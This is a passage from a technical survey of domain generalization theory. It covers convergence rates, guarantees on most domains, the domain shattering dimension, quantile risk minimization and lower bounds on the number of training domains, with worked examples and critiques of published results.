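The theorem also requires the average squared size of the embeddings to exceed some fixed positive amount in every direction of an infinite-dimensional function space, which is impossible. The kernel is bounded, so the total over all directions is finite, and only finitely many directions can exceed any fixed amount. As stated, then, the theorem applies to no meta-distribution. An earlier step in the proof does not use this condition and, under the remaining assumptions, gives the same rate for the average squared difference between the predictions of $\hat G$ and $G$ when both use the estimated embedding of a new domain.

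Holzleitner and colleagues tested the algorithm on simulated data with 100 training domains of 100 examples each. On 20 new domains, its mean squared error was 0.0029, compared with at least 0.0042 for both pooling and the method of Blanchard and colleagues. The true regression functions had an error of 0.0008. But they tried only widths of 0.001, 1 and 1,000 for $k_P$. Embeddings in this experiment can be at most $\sqrt2$ apart, so a width of 1,000 practically pools the domains and a width of 0.001 practically separates them. Only the width of 1 could have produced useful sharing between similar domains, so the comparison doesn't show how well a carefully tuned kernel method would have done.

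A more recent rate applies to neural networks. Liu and Zhou (2026), in *Ghost in the Kernel*, study linear transformers, whose computation grows linearly with context length instead of quadratically. Their model takes an input and, as context, a sample from the input's domain. They analyse it under the same two-stage sampling, with squared loss. The similarity between two such pairs is again the product of a context factor and an input factor. The context factor is linear in a kind of mean embedding, and the network then applies a nonlinear function to the result.

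Liu and Zhou prove a convergence rate that does not worsen as the input dimension grows. The rate depends on the regularity of the data distributions and of the features the model uses to represent them. It holds for the network with the lowest training loss in its class, which gradient descent may not find. The kernel method with hinge loss, by contrast, solves a convex problem, so it can find its minimum reliably. However, the result does not provide a rate for the kernel method, because it concerns a different class of predictors.

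## Low error on nearly every domain

A classifier with an average error of 25% might misdiagnose a quarter of the patients at every hospital. It might also be perfect at three quarters of hospitals and wrong about every patient at the rest. Its average risk $R_\mu(f)$ is 0.25 either way, so a bound on the average cannot distinguish the two cases. Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, use this example to argue for a stronger goal. Choose an acceptable error $\tau$ and a small fraction $\gamma$ of domains on which failure is tolerable, and require

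$$\Pr_{P\sim\mu}\big[R_P(f)\le\tau\big]\ \ge\ 1-\gamma.$$

With $\tau=0.3$ and $\gamma=0.05$, a classifier's error must be at most 30% in at least 95% of hospitals. Only the first classifier meets this requirement. The fraction $\gamma$ is separate from $\delta$, which is still the probability that an unlucky draw of training data invalidates the guarantee.

### From the average to most domains

An average-risk bound does imply something about most domains. Let $\sigma_b$ be the standard deviation of the domain risk between domains, as before. Cantelli's inequality, the one-sided form of Chebyshev's, says that with probability at least $1-\gamma$ a new domain satisfies

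$$R_P(f)\le R_\mu(f)+\sigma_b\sqrt{\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}}.$$

For $\gamma=0.05$ the square root is 4.36. The earlier X-ray program had an average error of about 22% and $\sigma_b=0.1$, so the inequality limits the error to 66% at 95% of hospitals. If error rates were normally distributed across hospitals, the factor would be 1.64 and the limit 38%. Cantelli's inequality is much weaker because it covers every distribution with that mean and variance, and some of them reach the limit. For example, a classifier that is perfect at 95% of hospitals and always wrong at the other 5% has a mean error of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.218, which puts the limit at exactly 1.

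In practice $\sigma_b$ is unknown. Li and colleagues replace it with something they can bound. For a loss between 0 and 1, the variance of the domain risk is at most its mean, so if $A$ is an upper bound on $R_\mu(f)$, then

$$R_P(f)\le A+\sqrt{\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,A}$$

for all but a fraction $\gamma$ of domains. At $\gamma=0.05$ this is below 1 only if $A$ is below 0.048. With their own Rademacher bound supplying $A$ at $\delta=0.05$, that takes about 7,300 training domains, even if the training error and both complexity terms are zero.

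Markov's inequality gives a simpler bound, $R_P(f)\le A/\gamma$, for the same fraction of domains. This bound is tighter whenever the formula above is informative. For $A=0.01$, it limits the error to 0.20, while the formula above limits it to 0.45.

Testing a finished classifier directly is far more efficient. If a classifier's error exceeds $\tau$ at more than 5% of hospitals, the chance that it stays below $\tau$ at all of $k$ randomly drawn hospitals is less than $0.95^k$, which drops below 0.05 at $k=59$. So 59 successes in a row are enough for 95% confidence, provided each hospital has enough labelled patients to measure the error accurately. Training has to deal with many candidate classifiers at once, a problem that Dwork and colleagues address.

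### Why pooling can pick the wrong predictor

Suppose one predictor has an error of 0.3 on every domain, while another has an error of 0 on half the domains and 0.5 on the other half. Pooling tends to select the second because its average error is lower, at 0.25. If the goal is an error of at most 0.3 on nearly every domain, however, the second predictor fails on half of them. Adding training domains makes pooling more likely to select this predictor.

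Dwork and colleagues instead use min-max ERM, which chooses the predictor whose highest error on any training domain is smallest:

$$\hat f=\arg\min_{f\in\mathcal F}\ \max_{i\le N}\ \hat R_{P_i}(f).$$

This rule picks the first predictor as soon as the training data include a domain on which the second one does badly.

The analysis assumes that the class contains a predictor with low error on every domain that $\mu$ produces, though it need not be the best predictor for any particular domain. The learner can then discard any candidate that does badly on even one training domain. For example, take 1,000 candidates and suppose we know their errors at the training hospitals exactly. A candidate that fails at more than 5% of hospitals passes at all $N$ training hospitals with probability below $0.95^N$. The chance that at least one such candidate passes at all of them is therefore below $1{,}000\times0.95^N$,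 which falls under 0.05 at $N=194$.

For an infinite class, we need a measure of how many different patterns of success and failure it can produce across domains.

### The domain shattering dimension

Fix the threshold $\tau$ and a margin $\alpha>0$. A class $\mathcal F$ shatters a set $S$ of domains if, for every subset $E$ of $S$, it contains a predictor $f_E$ with

$$R_P(f_E)<\tau-\alpha\ \text{ for every } P\in E,\qquad R_P(f_E)>\tau\ \text{ for every } P\in S\setminus E.$$

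The domain shattering dimension $D$ is the size of the largest set of domains that the class shatters. It resembles the VC dimension, with domains in place of points and low or high error in place of the two labels.

A small example uses the rule "call a cell a lymphocyte if its CD45 level is at least $t$", which has VC dimension 1. Let $\tau=0.3$ and $\alpha=0.05$, so errors below 0.25 count as low and errors above 0.3 count as high. Patient A's cells are 40% lymphocytes, all at level 2, and 60% other cells at level 0. Patient B's cells are 20% lymphocytes at level 1, 20% other cells at level 3, and 60% other cells at level 0.

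| Threshold $t$ | Error on A | Error on B | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.2 | low, low |
| 2 | 0 | 0.4 | low, high |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | high, high |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | high, low |

All four patterns occur, so the class shatters the two patients and the dimension for this pair is 2. We therefore can't tell whether a threshold works for B from the fact that it works well for A. If we raise $\alpha$ to 0.15, an error must be below 0.15 to count as low. No threshold has an error that low on B, so the dimension falls to 1.

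An older measure, the fat-shattering dimension, lets $\tau$ differ from one domain to another. Dwork and colleagues use the same $\tau$ for every domain because the older measure can be much too large. For example, if every predictor in the class has an error below 0.3 on every domain, the learner can achieve an error below 0.3 without seeing any domains, yet the predictors may still produce many patterns around a threshold of 0.1.

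### How many domains are enough

Suppose the training data give every predictor's error on every training domain to within $\varepsilon$, and that some predictor in the class has an error of at most $\tau-\alpha-2\varepsilon$ on every domain. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, min-max ERM returns a predictor with

$$\Pr_{P\sim\mu}\big[R_P(\hat f)>\tau\big]\ \le\ O\!\left(\frac{D\ln^2N+\ln(1/\delta)}{N}\right).$$

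The number of domains needed is $D/\gamma$, up to logarithmic factors. The failure rate shrinks as $1/N$, instead of the $1/\sqrt N$ in the bounds on average risk, because a good predictor never fails on a training domain, so the learner can rule out any candidate that does.

The proof has four steps.

1. The good predictor has a measured error below $\tau-\alpha-\varepsilon$ on each training domain. The highest measured error of $\hat f$ cannot be larger than that of the good predictor, so its true error is below $\tau-\alpha$ on all of them.

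2. Label a domain 1 for a given predictor if the error there exceeds $\tau$, and 0 if it is below $\tau-\alpha$. Leave it unlabelled in between. Each predictor now acts as a classifier of domains that sometimes abstains, and the VC dimension of these classifiers is exactly $D$.

3. Imagine a second sample of $N$ domains. A predictor that fails on more than a fraction $\gamma$ of all domains will probably fail on more than $\gamma N/2$ of the second sample. We can generate the two samples by drawing $2N$ domains and splitting them at random. The chance that every failure lands in the second half is at most $(1-\gamma/4)^N$.

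4. Multiply this probability by the number of patterns that the class can produce on $2N$ domains. For ordinary classifiers that number is at most of order $N^D$. For classifiers that may abstain, a result by Alon and colleagues gives $N^{O(D\ln N)}$, which is where the squared logarithm in the bound comes from.

The argument doesn't require two classes, so it also covers regression. The algorithm doesn't use $\tau$ or $\alpha$, and raising both together leaves the requirement on the good predictor unchanged and cannot increase $D$. A single training run therefore gives a range of guarantees, with looser error limits holding on more domains.

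The learner needs a lot of labelled data, because every training domain must have enough examples to measure the error of every predictor. For a class of VC dimension $d$, that is of order $(d+\ln(N/\delta))/\varepsilon^2$ examples per domain. The logarithm of $N$ comes from requiring accurate estimates on all domains at once, as *Set Valued Predictions For Robust Domain Generalization* (2025) also does. In *Rural Readiness*, Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu (2026) reduce the number of labels by accepting predictors that fail on a small fraction of the training domains, say 1%. The learner can then collect labels from a random subset of the domains, and the total number of examples grows with the inverse of the tolerated fraction instead of with $N$. With 1,000 domains and a tolerance of 1%, this reduces the total roughly tenfold. The number of domains must still grow with $D$, and the tolerated fraction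 adds to the failure rate on new domains.

### A nearly matching lower bound

Dwork and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do much better than min-max ERM. Their proof takes $D$ domains that the class shatters and gives each one a twin, made by reversing the labels and mixing in some inputs that every predictor in the class gets right. No predictor has low error on both a domain and its twin. The distribution $\mu$ puts most of its probability on a trivially easy domain and spreads the remaining $4\gamma$ over $D$ rare ones, each chosen by a coin flip to be either the original or the twin. If a rare domain is missing from the training data, the learner fails on it with probability at least $1/2$, because it has no information about which version was chosen. To succeed, it has to see about half of the rare domains, which requires $N\ge D/(16\gamma)$. For $D=100$ and $\gamma=0.05$,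 that is 125 training domains.

There are two gaps between this result and the upper bound. First, the lower bound applies to a stricter error limit. With $\tau=0.3$ and $\alpha=0.1$, min-max ERM guarantees errors of at most 0.3, while the lower bound covers only targets below 0.222. Second, the twins might not belong to the original family of domains. Some families need no training domains, even though $D$ is large. For instance, if no two hospitals share a type of patient, a learner that knows the family can choose in advance a predictor that does as well as possible at every hospital.

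### How large the dimension can be

The domain shattering dimension is hard to compute, as Dwork and colleagues acknowledge, but they bound it by the VC dimension $d$. Whatever the family of domains,

$$D=O\big(d\ln(1/\alpha)\big).$$

For the CD45 rule, the logarithm comes from counting thresholds. Shattering $D$ patients takes $2^D$ thresholds, one for each pattern. In increasing order, each step from one threshold to the next changes the pattern, so the error on at least one patient moves by more than $\alpha$. More than a fraction $\alpha$ of that patient's cells then lie between the two thresholds, which can happen fewer than $1/\alpha$ times per patient. So $2^D-1<D/\alpha$, which allows at most 9 patients for $\alpha=0.01$.

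The general proof replaces each domain with a representative sample of order $D/\alpha^2$ points. The $2^D$ predictors must each label the combined sample differently, but a class of VC dimension $d$ can label it in only a limited number of ways.

The logarithm is unavoidable. Dwork, Hu and Shao construct domains on which the error of a threshold rule alternates between just above and just below 0.3 as the threshold rises. With this construction, threshold rules shatter 4 domains for $\alpha=0.01$ and 7 for $\alpha=0.001$. Using $d$ separate copies gives a class of VC dimension $d$ that shatters $d$ times as many. A class that is learnable on a single domain is also learnable across domains in this sense if it contains a predictor that is good on all of them.

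$D$ is smaller when the domains are similar. Let the distance between two domains be the largest difference in error over all predictors whose error is at most $\tau$ on at least one of them. If every domain in the family lies within $\alpha/2$ of one of $m$ reference domains, then $D\le m$. Suppose two domains are within $\alpha/2$ of the same reference domain, and a predictor has error below $\tau-\alpha$ on the first. Its error is then below $\tau-\alpha/2$ on the reference domain and below $\tau$ on the second, so the class cannot shatter the pair.

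If one reference domain is enough, a single training domain is also enough. For example, suppose all hospitals share the same labelling rule, and the frequency of each patient type at every hospital is between 0.9 and 1/0.9 times its frequency in the reference domain. A predictor with 20% error at one hospital then has at most 25% error at any other.

### When no predictor is good everywhere

Suppose 1% of hospitals record the diagnosis in reverse but are otherwise identical to the rest. As in the earlier example of reversed labels, no predictor that uses only $x$ has an error below 0.5 at both kinds of hospital. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee for $\tau=0.3$, even though some predictor might be perfect at 99% of hospitals.

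Min-max ERM can also do much worse than pooling here. A sample of 100 hospitals includes at least one reversed hospital 63% of the time. Min-max ERM then selects a predictor with an error of about 0.5 at both kinds of hospital. If half of all patients are ill, that predictor might label everyone ill. Pooling would almost certainly choose a predictor that works at 99% of hospitals.

A learner can avoid this by choosing the predictor that fails on the fewest training domains, but it can then no longer discard a predictor after one failure. With 1,000 candidates and exactly known errors, Hoeffding's inequality requires 1,981 domains to ensure that no candidate's true failure rate exceeds its observed rate by more than 5 percentage points, compared with 194 when some predictor never fails.

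### Minimizing a quantile

Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, approach the same goal from the other side. Instead of fixing the error limit $\tau$ and reducing the fraction of failures, they fix the fraction and make the limit as low as possible. For a level $q=1-\gamma$, quantile risk minimization solves

$$\min_{f\in\mathcal F}\ \min\big\{t:\ \Pr_{P\sim\mu}[R_P(f)\le t]\ge q\big\}.$$

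The inner minimum is the $q$-quantile of the domain risk. At $q=1$ it is the worst risk on any domain, ignoring domains of probability zero. At $q=0.5$ it is the median, which equals the mean if the risk distribution is symmetric. The objective does not require a predictor to work on every domain. In the reversed-diagnosis example, it ignores the reversed hospitals for any $q$ up to 0.99.

The three targets can each favour a different predictor:

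| Domain risks of the predictor | Average | 90% quantile | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 on half the domains, 0.50 on the rest | **0.25** | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.28 on 95% of domains, 0.40 on the rest | 0.286 | **0.28** | 0.40 |
| 0.30 on every domain | 0.30 | 0.30 | **0.30** |

A company paid for each correct diagnosis might reasonably choose the first predictor, while a regulator would probably prefer one of the other two. Some of the targets are also easier to estimate from a sample of domains. A sample of 100 hospitals contains about ten from the worst tenth, enough to roughly estimate the 90% quantile. But the worst case may depend on a one-in-a-thousand type of hospital, which a sample of that size misses about 90% of the time.

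With few domains, the observed quantile is a poor guide, because it can never exceed the highest training risk. Eastwood and colleagues therefore smooth the distribution by placing a small bell curve on each training risk, and then minimize the quantile of the smoothed distribution by gradient descent. A simpler version fits a single normal distribution. With $\hat m$ and $\hat s$ as the mean and standard deviation of the training risks, and $\Phi$ as the standard normal distribution function, it minimizes

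$$\hat m+\Phi^{-1}(q)\,\hat s.$$

At $q=0.95$ the multiplier is 1.64, compared with 4.36 in Cantelli's inequality. Cantelli's multiplier is larger because the inequality doesn't assume a shape for the distribution of risks.

Their theorem guarantees that, with high probability, every predictor in the class has a risk of at most $t+\varepsilon_1$ on at least a fraction $q-\varepsilon_2$ of new domains, where $t$ is the predictor's estimated $q$-quantile. The error $\varepsilon_1$ vanishes as $n$ grows, and $\varepsilon_2$ vanishes as $N$ grows if the smoothing is reduced at a suitable rate.

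The constants are too large for practical use. Even with the complexity term at its minimum and no error from smoothing, the bound needs about 130,000 domains for $\varepsilon_2=0.05$ at 95% confidence. Eastwood and colleagues derive a rate for $\varepsilon_2$ by assuming that every predictor's risk has a continuous distribution across domains. That assumption excludes any predictor with the same risk on all domains, the kind their next result is about.

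### The causal limit

Let $X_1$ be a cause of $Y$ and $X_2$ an effect, with $Y=X_1+N_Y$ and $X_2=Y+N_2$. The noise $N_Y$ has variance 2 in every domain, but the variance $v$ of $N_2$ differs between domains. A predictor $(1-b)X_1+bX_2$ has the domain risk

$$2(1-b)^2+b^2v.$$

Other combinations of the two variables only add error. The causal predictor, which uses only the causes of $Y$, has $b=0$ and a risk of 2 everywhere. Using $X_2$ as well lowers the risk when $v$ is small and raises it when $v$ is large. Since the risk rises with $v$, its $q$-quantile is the risk at $v_q$, the $q$-quantile of $v$, which is smallest at $b=2/(2+v_q)$. If the median of $v$ is 1, quantile risk minimization at $q=0.5$ gives $b=2/3$. As $q$ approaches 1, $v_q$ grows without limit if $v$ is unbounded, and $b$ tends to 0. In simulations with 1,000 domains, Eastwood and colleagues found that the fitted coefficients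 approached those of the causal predictor as $q$ approached 1.

But if $v$ never exceeds 6, the exact objective at $q=1$ gives $b=0.25$ and a worst-case risk of 1.5, which is lower than the causal predictor's 2. The algorithm still approaches the causal predictor as $q$ tends to 1, because $\Phi^{-1}(q)$ tends to infinity and any difference between the training risks eventually outweighs everything else. The causal limit in this case comes from how the algorithm extrapolates beyond the training risks, not from minimizing the true quantile.

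In general, Eastwood and colleagues prove that as $q$ tends to 1 the algorithm approaches the lowest-risk predictor among those with equal risk on all training domains, if the class contains one. With bell-curve smoothing, this requires a suitable rule for the width of the curves. They then show that this predictor is the causal one under four further conditions:

- $Y$ is a linear function of the observed variables plus noise.
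- The predictors are linear and the loss is squared error.
- The causal predictor has the same risk in every domain.
- The domains differ enough that no other linear predictor has a constant risk at least as low.

The third condition fails if some hospitals have noisier outcomes than others. If the variance of $N_Y$ changes between domains and $v$ does not, the causal predictor's risk varies, but predicting from $X_2$ alone has a constant risk of $v$. The algorithm then converges to a predictor that uses the effect instead of the cause.

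### Experiments with quantiles

On ColoredMNIST, where colour predicts the label in training but misleads in the test domain, pooling scored 27.9%, the quantile method 71.4%, and a model trained on grey digits 72.1%. The quantile method needed to start from a network already trained by pooling to score this high, and from a random start it scored 53.4%. Eastwood and colleagues also used labelled data from the test domain to choose the settings, and tried only levels $q$ within $e^{-100}$ of 1. With two training domains, such a level cannot be a meaningful probability of success, so the experiment tests the method's preference for equal risks across domains.

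The iWildCam data are better suited to the theory. The task is to identify animals in photographs from 243 training cameras and 48 new ones. The table gives the loss on the new cameras.

| Training method | Average | Median | 90% quantile | 99% quantile | Worst camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooling | 1.31 | 0.76 | 2.73 | 4.99 | 5.25 |
| Quantile, $q=0.25$ | 2.03 | 2.70 | 3.48 | 5.03 | 5.26 |
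| Quantile, $q=0.5$ | 1.11 | 0.68 | 2.15 | 4.04 | 4.11 |
| Quantile, $q=0.75$ | 1.05 | 0.68 | 2.35 | 4.88 | 5.45 |
| Quantile, $q=0.9$ | 0.98 | 0.63 | 1.81 | 4.11 | 4.48 |
| Quantile, $q=0.99$ | 0.99 | 0.64 | 2.00 | 3.44 | 3.55 |

Training at $q=0.9$ gave the lowest 90% quantile, and training at $q=0.99$ gave the lowest 99% quantile. But $q=0.9$ also beat $q=0.5$ at the median and beat pooling on average, which the theory does not predict. Eastwood and colleagues suggest that 48 cameras may be too few, or that the new cameras are harder than a random draw would be. The quantile models also started from the network trained by pooling, so the extra training may explain some of the improvement.

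On a molecular data set with 44,930 training domains, pooling had the lowest average loss, 0.051 against 0.053 for $q=0.99$. The quantile method reduced the loss on the worst new domain from 16.0 to 7.2. The domains contain fewer than four molecules on average, so a high domain loss may reflect one difficult molecule more than a difficult domain. The published comparison with other methods on these data is unreliable. Two of those methods have exactly the same quantiles as on the camera data, and one has a median loss of 1.24 but an average of 0.073, which is impossible for nonnegative losses.

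On five DomainBed data sets, the average accuracy was 64.1%, compared with 63.3% for pooling and 64.6% for the best competitor. These data sets have four or six domains each, too few to draw conclusions about quantiles.

Eastwood and colleagues propose making $q$ a real probability by choosing 100 US hospitals at random, training on their data and deploying the system nationwide. If a predictor fixed in advance exceeded the error limit at 5 of the 100 hospitals, the share of hospitals nationwide where it exceeds the limit could still be as high as 10%, at 95% confidence. The uncertainty would be greater for a predictor trained on the same 100 hospitals.

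## How many training domains are needed, and whether domain labels help

The upper bounds so far limit the error of particular methods after training on $N$ domains, but they leave open whether a better algorithm could work with far fewer. Lower bounds address this question through constructed problems that are hard for every algorithm.

### The error no algorithm can avoid

Suppose there are 100 types of patient, all equally common, and each hospital treats only one type. Patients of the same type are either all ill or all healthy, and the diagnosis for one type gives no clue about the others. After training on $N$ hospitals, the chance that a new hospital treats a type missing from the training data is $0.99^N$. If coin flips had decided the diagnoses, any algorithm would be wrong half the time on a missing type, so its expected error would be at least

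$$\tfrac12\times0.99^N.$$

This error is 45% for 10 hospitals and 18% for 100, and it takes 390 hospitals to get it below 1%. Extra patients from the same hospital don't reduce it, because they are all copies of the first. Since the error is an average over all possible assignments of diagnoses, every algorithm must do at least this badly on some assignment.

Gouk, Bohdal and colleagues (2022), in *On the Limitations of General Purpose Domain Generalisation Methods*, use single-point domains like these in their proofs. The work is a revised version, from 2024, of the paper by Li and colleagues. It studies the minimax excess risk,

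$$\inf_A\ \sup_\mu\ \Big\{\mathbb E\big[R_\mu(A(S))\big]-\inf_{f\in\mathcal F}R_\mu(f)\Big\},$$

where $A$ is a learning algorithm and $S$ is its training data. The expression in braces is the excess risk, the amount by which the algorithm's average risk exceeds that of the best predictor in the class. The supremum picks the meta-distribution on which the algorithm does worst, and the infimum picks the algorithm whose worst case is least bad.

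### When domains disagree about the labels

Wang, Wu and Zhang, in *Lost Domain Generalization Is a Natural Consequence of Lack of Training Domains* (2024), state a lower bound for learners with unlimited data from each training domain. For a class whose VC dimension is at least $m$ and at most $N$, the minimax excess risk is at least

$$c\,\min\left(\frac{m-1}{Nh},\ \sqrt{\frac{m-1}{N}}\right).$$

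Here $c$ is a fixed constant, $m$ is the number of distinct inputs in the hard problem, and $h$, between 0 and 1, measures how much domains agree about the labels.

In the hard problem, every domain contains the same $m$ inputs, and each input has a hidden label that the learner has to recover. Each domain has its own random label for each input, which matches the hidden one with probability $(1+h)/2$. The domains agree completely if $h=1$, and their labels are coin flips if $h=0$. The formula contains $m-1$ because one input always has the label 0.

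However, this problem is too easy to support the bound. With unlimited data, the learner finds out each domain's version of every label, so $N$ domains give $N$ votes on each input. By Hoeffding's inequality, a majority vote is wrong with probability at most $e^{-Nh^2/2}$. For $N=1{,}000$ and $h=0.5$, that is below $10^{-50}$, whereas the formula with $m=101$ and the constant from the proof gives an excess risk of at least 0.4%. The proof wrongly measures the information in a domain as if the learner saw only one random example from it.

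The formula is correct for a different problem, in which each domain contains only one input, as in the hospital example. Suppose a domain contains each of $m-1$ inputs with uncertain labels with probability $p$, and otherwise contains an input whose label is known. Each uncertain input then appears in about $Np$ training domains. The learner needs about $1/h^2$ noisy labels to tell which label is more common for an input, so if $p$ is about $1/(Nh^2)$, it gets a fixed fraction of the uncertain inputs wrong. Each mistake adds $ph$ to the average risk, so the total is of order $(m-1)ph=(m-1)/(Nh)$.

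The probabilities cannot add up to more than 1, so this argument requires $h\ge\sqrt{(m-1)/N}$. For smaller $h$, we can use a problem with $h$ increased to that value, which gives the square-root term. Working out the constants gives $c=1/27$.

To reach an excess risk of $\varepsilon$, the number of domains must therefore be at least

$$N\ \ge\ \min\left(\frac{c\,(m-1)}{h\varepsilon},\ \frac{c^2(m-1)}{\varepsilon^2}\right).$$

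With $m=101$ and a target of one percentage point, this comes to 741 domains for $h=0.5$ and 1,372 for $h$ close to zero. The $1/\sqrt N$ rate in the earlier upper bound for pooling is therefore the best possible in the worst case. Real problems can be much easier, since hospitals usually treat many types of patient.

### Adding domains in an experiment

Wang and colleagues also measured how accuracy changes with the number of training domains. They trained nine algorithms on ColoredMNIST and RotatedMNIST with between 2 and 192 domains, using five random seeds and default settings. In their version of ColoredMNIST, a digit's shape again predicts the label 75% of the time. Each training domain has its own probability, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, that colour disagrees with the label. In the test domain this probability is 0.5, so colour doesn't help predict the label and no classifier's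 expected accuracy can exceed 75%.

The table gives test accuracy for six of the algorithms, using the version of each model that scored best on held-out examples from the training domains. IRM looks for an invariant predictor. GroupDRO gives high-loss domains more weight, Mixup trains on blends of examples, MLDG simulates testing on new domains by holding out some domains during training, and CORAL aligns feature statistics across domains.

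| Training domains | Pooling | IRM | GroupDRO | Mixup | MLDG | CORAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 67.0% | 55.0% | 67.1% | 60.8% | 67.4% | 65.9% |
| 10 | 72.3% | 66.9% | 72.2% | 71.6% | 72.7% | 72.3% |
| 24 | 73.3% | 69.1% | 73.6% | 72.7% | 73.7% | 73.5% |
| 48 | 73.9% | 72.2% | 74.0% | 73.5% | 74.1% | 73.9% |
| 192 | 74.4% | 72.9% | 74.4% | 74.2% | 74.6% | 74.4% |

Pooling improved by 5.3 points from 4 to 10 training domains, but by only 2.1 more from 10 to 192. With 192 domains it was close to the 75% ceiling, and no other method in the table beat it by more than 0.3 points. IRM did worse than pooling throughout.

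The choice of test domain partly explains these results. The test domain lies in the middle of the range of training domains, where colour's average relation to the label is zero, and pooling learns that average. An ideal pooled classifier would follow colour instead of shape only if the average probability that colour and label disagree was below 0.25 or above 0.75. With random training domains, this happens 25% of the time for two domains, 8% for four and 0.5% for ten. With four domains, an ideal pooled classifier would therefore average about 73% accuracy, so much of the shortfall must come from imperfect training.

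Each domain had 7,000 images, so adding domains also added data. Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with between 1,000 and 20,000 images per domain. Accuracy generally still rose with the number of domains, though with 1,000 images it fluctuated a lot. They ran each of these settings only once.

Gouk and colleagues separated the two effects by keeping the total number of training images constant. They placed handwritten digits on a larger canvas and treated each of 1,369 possible positions as a domain. A convolutional network designed to ignore position needed only a few training domains to approach its best accuracy. It needed more when domains also included rotated digits, and more still as rotations became more frequent. A network without this design needed many more domains, with or without rotations. The number of domains needed therefore depends heavily on how well the class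 of predictors suits the differences between domains.

### How many domains the benchmarks have

Wang and colleagues list the number of domains in DomainBed and in WILDS, a collection of data sets with more realistic differences between domains. Their counts include the test domains.

| Collection | Data set | Domains |
|---|---|---|
| WILDS | OGB-MolPCBA (molecules) | 120,084 |
| WILDS | iWildCam (wildlife cameras) | 323 |
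| WILDS | FMoW (satellite images) | 80 |
| WILDS | RxRx1 (cell images) | 51 |
| WILDS | GlobalWheat (wheat fields) | 47 |
| WILDS | CivilComments (online comments) | 16 |
| WILDS | Camelyon17 (tumours) | 5 |
| DomainBed | RotatedMNIST, DomainNet | 6 each |
| DomainBed | PACS, VLCS, OfficeHome, Terra Incognita | 4 each |
| DomainBed | ColoredMNIST | 3 |

*NICO Towards Better Benchmarking for Domain Generalization* (2023) explains that the usual procedure holds out one domain for testing, which leaves only three for training on PACS, VLCS and OfficeHome. Every data set in DomainBed has fewer than the 17 training domains that the earlier Rademacher bound requires.

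Wang and colleagues blame this shortage for the failure of specialized methods to beat pooling on DomainBed. That is plausible for some of the data sets, but less so for the standard version of ColoredMNIST, where colour predicts the label well in both training domains and is misleading only in the test domain. More training domains would help only if colour were misleading in some of them too.

### Whether any method can improve on pooling

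Pooling ignores domain labels, but Gouk and colleagues concluded that no method can do substantially better in three settings where the posterior is the same in every domain. They compared upper bounds on pooling's excess risk with lower bounds for all algorithms. The table gives the order of the bounds for typical classes, whose Rademacher complexity on $M$ examples is of order $1/\sqrt M$.

| Further assumption | Pooling, at most | Any algorithm, at least |
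|---|---|---|
| None | $\frac1{\sqrt{Nn}}+\frac1{\sqrt N}$ | $\frac1{\sqrt{Nn}}+\frac1{\sqrt N}$ |
| Any two domains are within distance $\sigma$ | $\frac1{\sqrt{Nn}}+\min\big(\sigma,\frac1{\sqrt N}\big)$ | $\frac1{\sqrt{Nn}}+\frac\sigma{\sqrt N}$ |
| Densities of any two domains differ by at most a factor $\rho$ | $\frac\rho{\sqrt{Nn}}+(\rho-1)\times\text{training error}$ | $\frac1{\sqrt{Nn}}$ |

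Without a further assumption, this is covariate shift, and the upper and lower bounds match. The lower bound combines two kinds of hard problem. If $\mu$ always produces the same domain, the learner has $Nn$ independent examples and faces an ordinary learning problem. If every domain consists of one repeated example, the learner has only $N$ independent examples. The worst-case error over all problems is at least the average of the errors on these two, so the lower bound includes both terms. These results concern expected error, so they do not rely on the paper's faulty high-probability bound, discussed earlier.

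In the setting with a limited distance $\sigma$, hospitals might share most of their patient population and differ only in a fraction $\sigma$ of patients. The argument that pooling is near-optimal is weaker here, because the bounds differ by a factor of up to $1/\sigma$ when $N$ is large. But for a finite class of $K$ predictors, most of this gap disappears. No predictor's risk can vary by more than $\sigma$ between domains, so the expected error from seeing only $N$ domains is at most $\sigma\sqrt{\ln K/(2N)}$. With $K=1{,}000$, $\sigma=0.1$ and ten domains, this is 5.9 percentage points.

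If the density ratio is at most $\rho$, any patient who could appear at one hospital could appear at all of them. A predictor that makes no errors on enough data from one hospital must then have low error at every hospital, so a single domain can be enough. If the training error is not zero, the bound includes a term that does not shrink with more data. For example, this term is 5 percentage points when $\rho=1.5$ and the training error is 10%.

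These results compare only rates, so another method could still halve the error of pooling on a particular problem. They also don't cover problems where the posterior varies between domains. On those problems, a predictor that also uses the marginal can do far better than one that uses only $x$, as in the earlier example with a moving threshold. Training such a predictor requires knowing which inputs came from the same domain. Domain labels also matter when the goal is low error on nearly every domain, because pooling can then choose the wrong predictor.

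In 2026, Dwork and colleagues wrote that Gouk and colleagues had identified specific settings in which specialized methods cannot fundamentally improve on pooling. They also cited recent experiments in which carefully tuned pooling was highly competitive on standard benchmarks.

### Faster algorithms from domain labels

Lower bounds on excess risk account for the amount of data but not for computing time. For some classes of predictors, finding the one with the lowest training error would take impossibly long, but grouping the data by domain can make an efficient algorithm possible. *Learn to Expect the Unexpected* (Garg, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) gives examples involving decision trees, noisy labels and feature selection.

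A decision tree classifies a patient through a series of yes-or-no questions, and each path ends at a leaf with a diagnosis. Suppose each patient has $b$ yes-or-no attributes, and some tree with $s$ leaves diagnoses every patient correctly. Garg and colleagues assume that all patients in a domain belong to the same leaf. For example, one clinic might see only patients who have a fever and no cough, all of whom are ill. The learner knows which patients came from the same clinic, but not which leaf they belong to. The algorithm has three steps.

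1. Keep the training clinics whose patients are ill.
2. For each one, list every attribute value that all $n$ of its patients share.
3. Diagnose a new patient as ill if they match a whole list from at least one clinic.

The algorithm never diagnoses a healthy patient as ill. Every list includes the conditions that define its leaf, so anyone who matches a list belongs to its leaf. But the algorithm can miss an ill patient for two reasons.

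The patient's leaf may be absent from the training data. A leaf with probability $p$ is absent from all $N$ domains with probability $(1-p)^N$, so it adds at most $p(1-p)^N\le1/N$ to the error. The $s$ leaves together add at most $s/N$.

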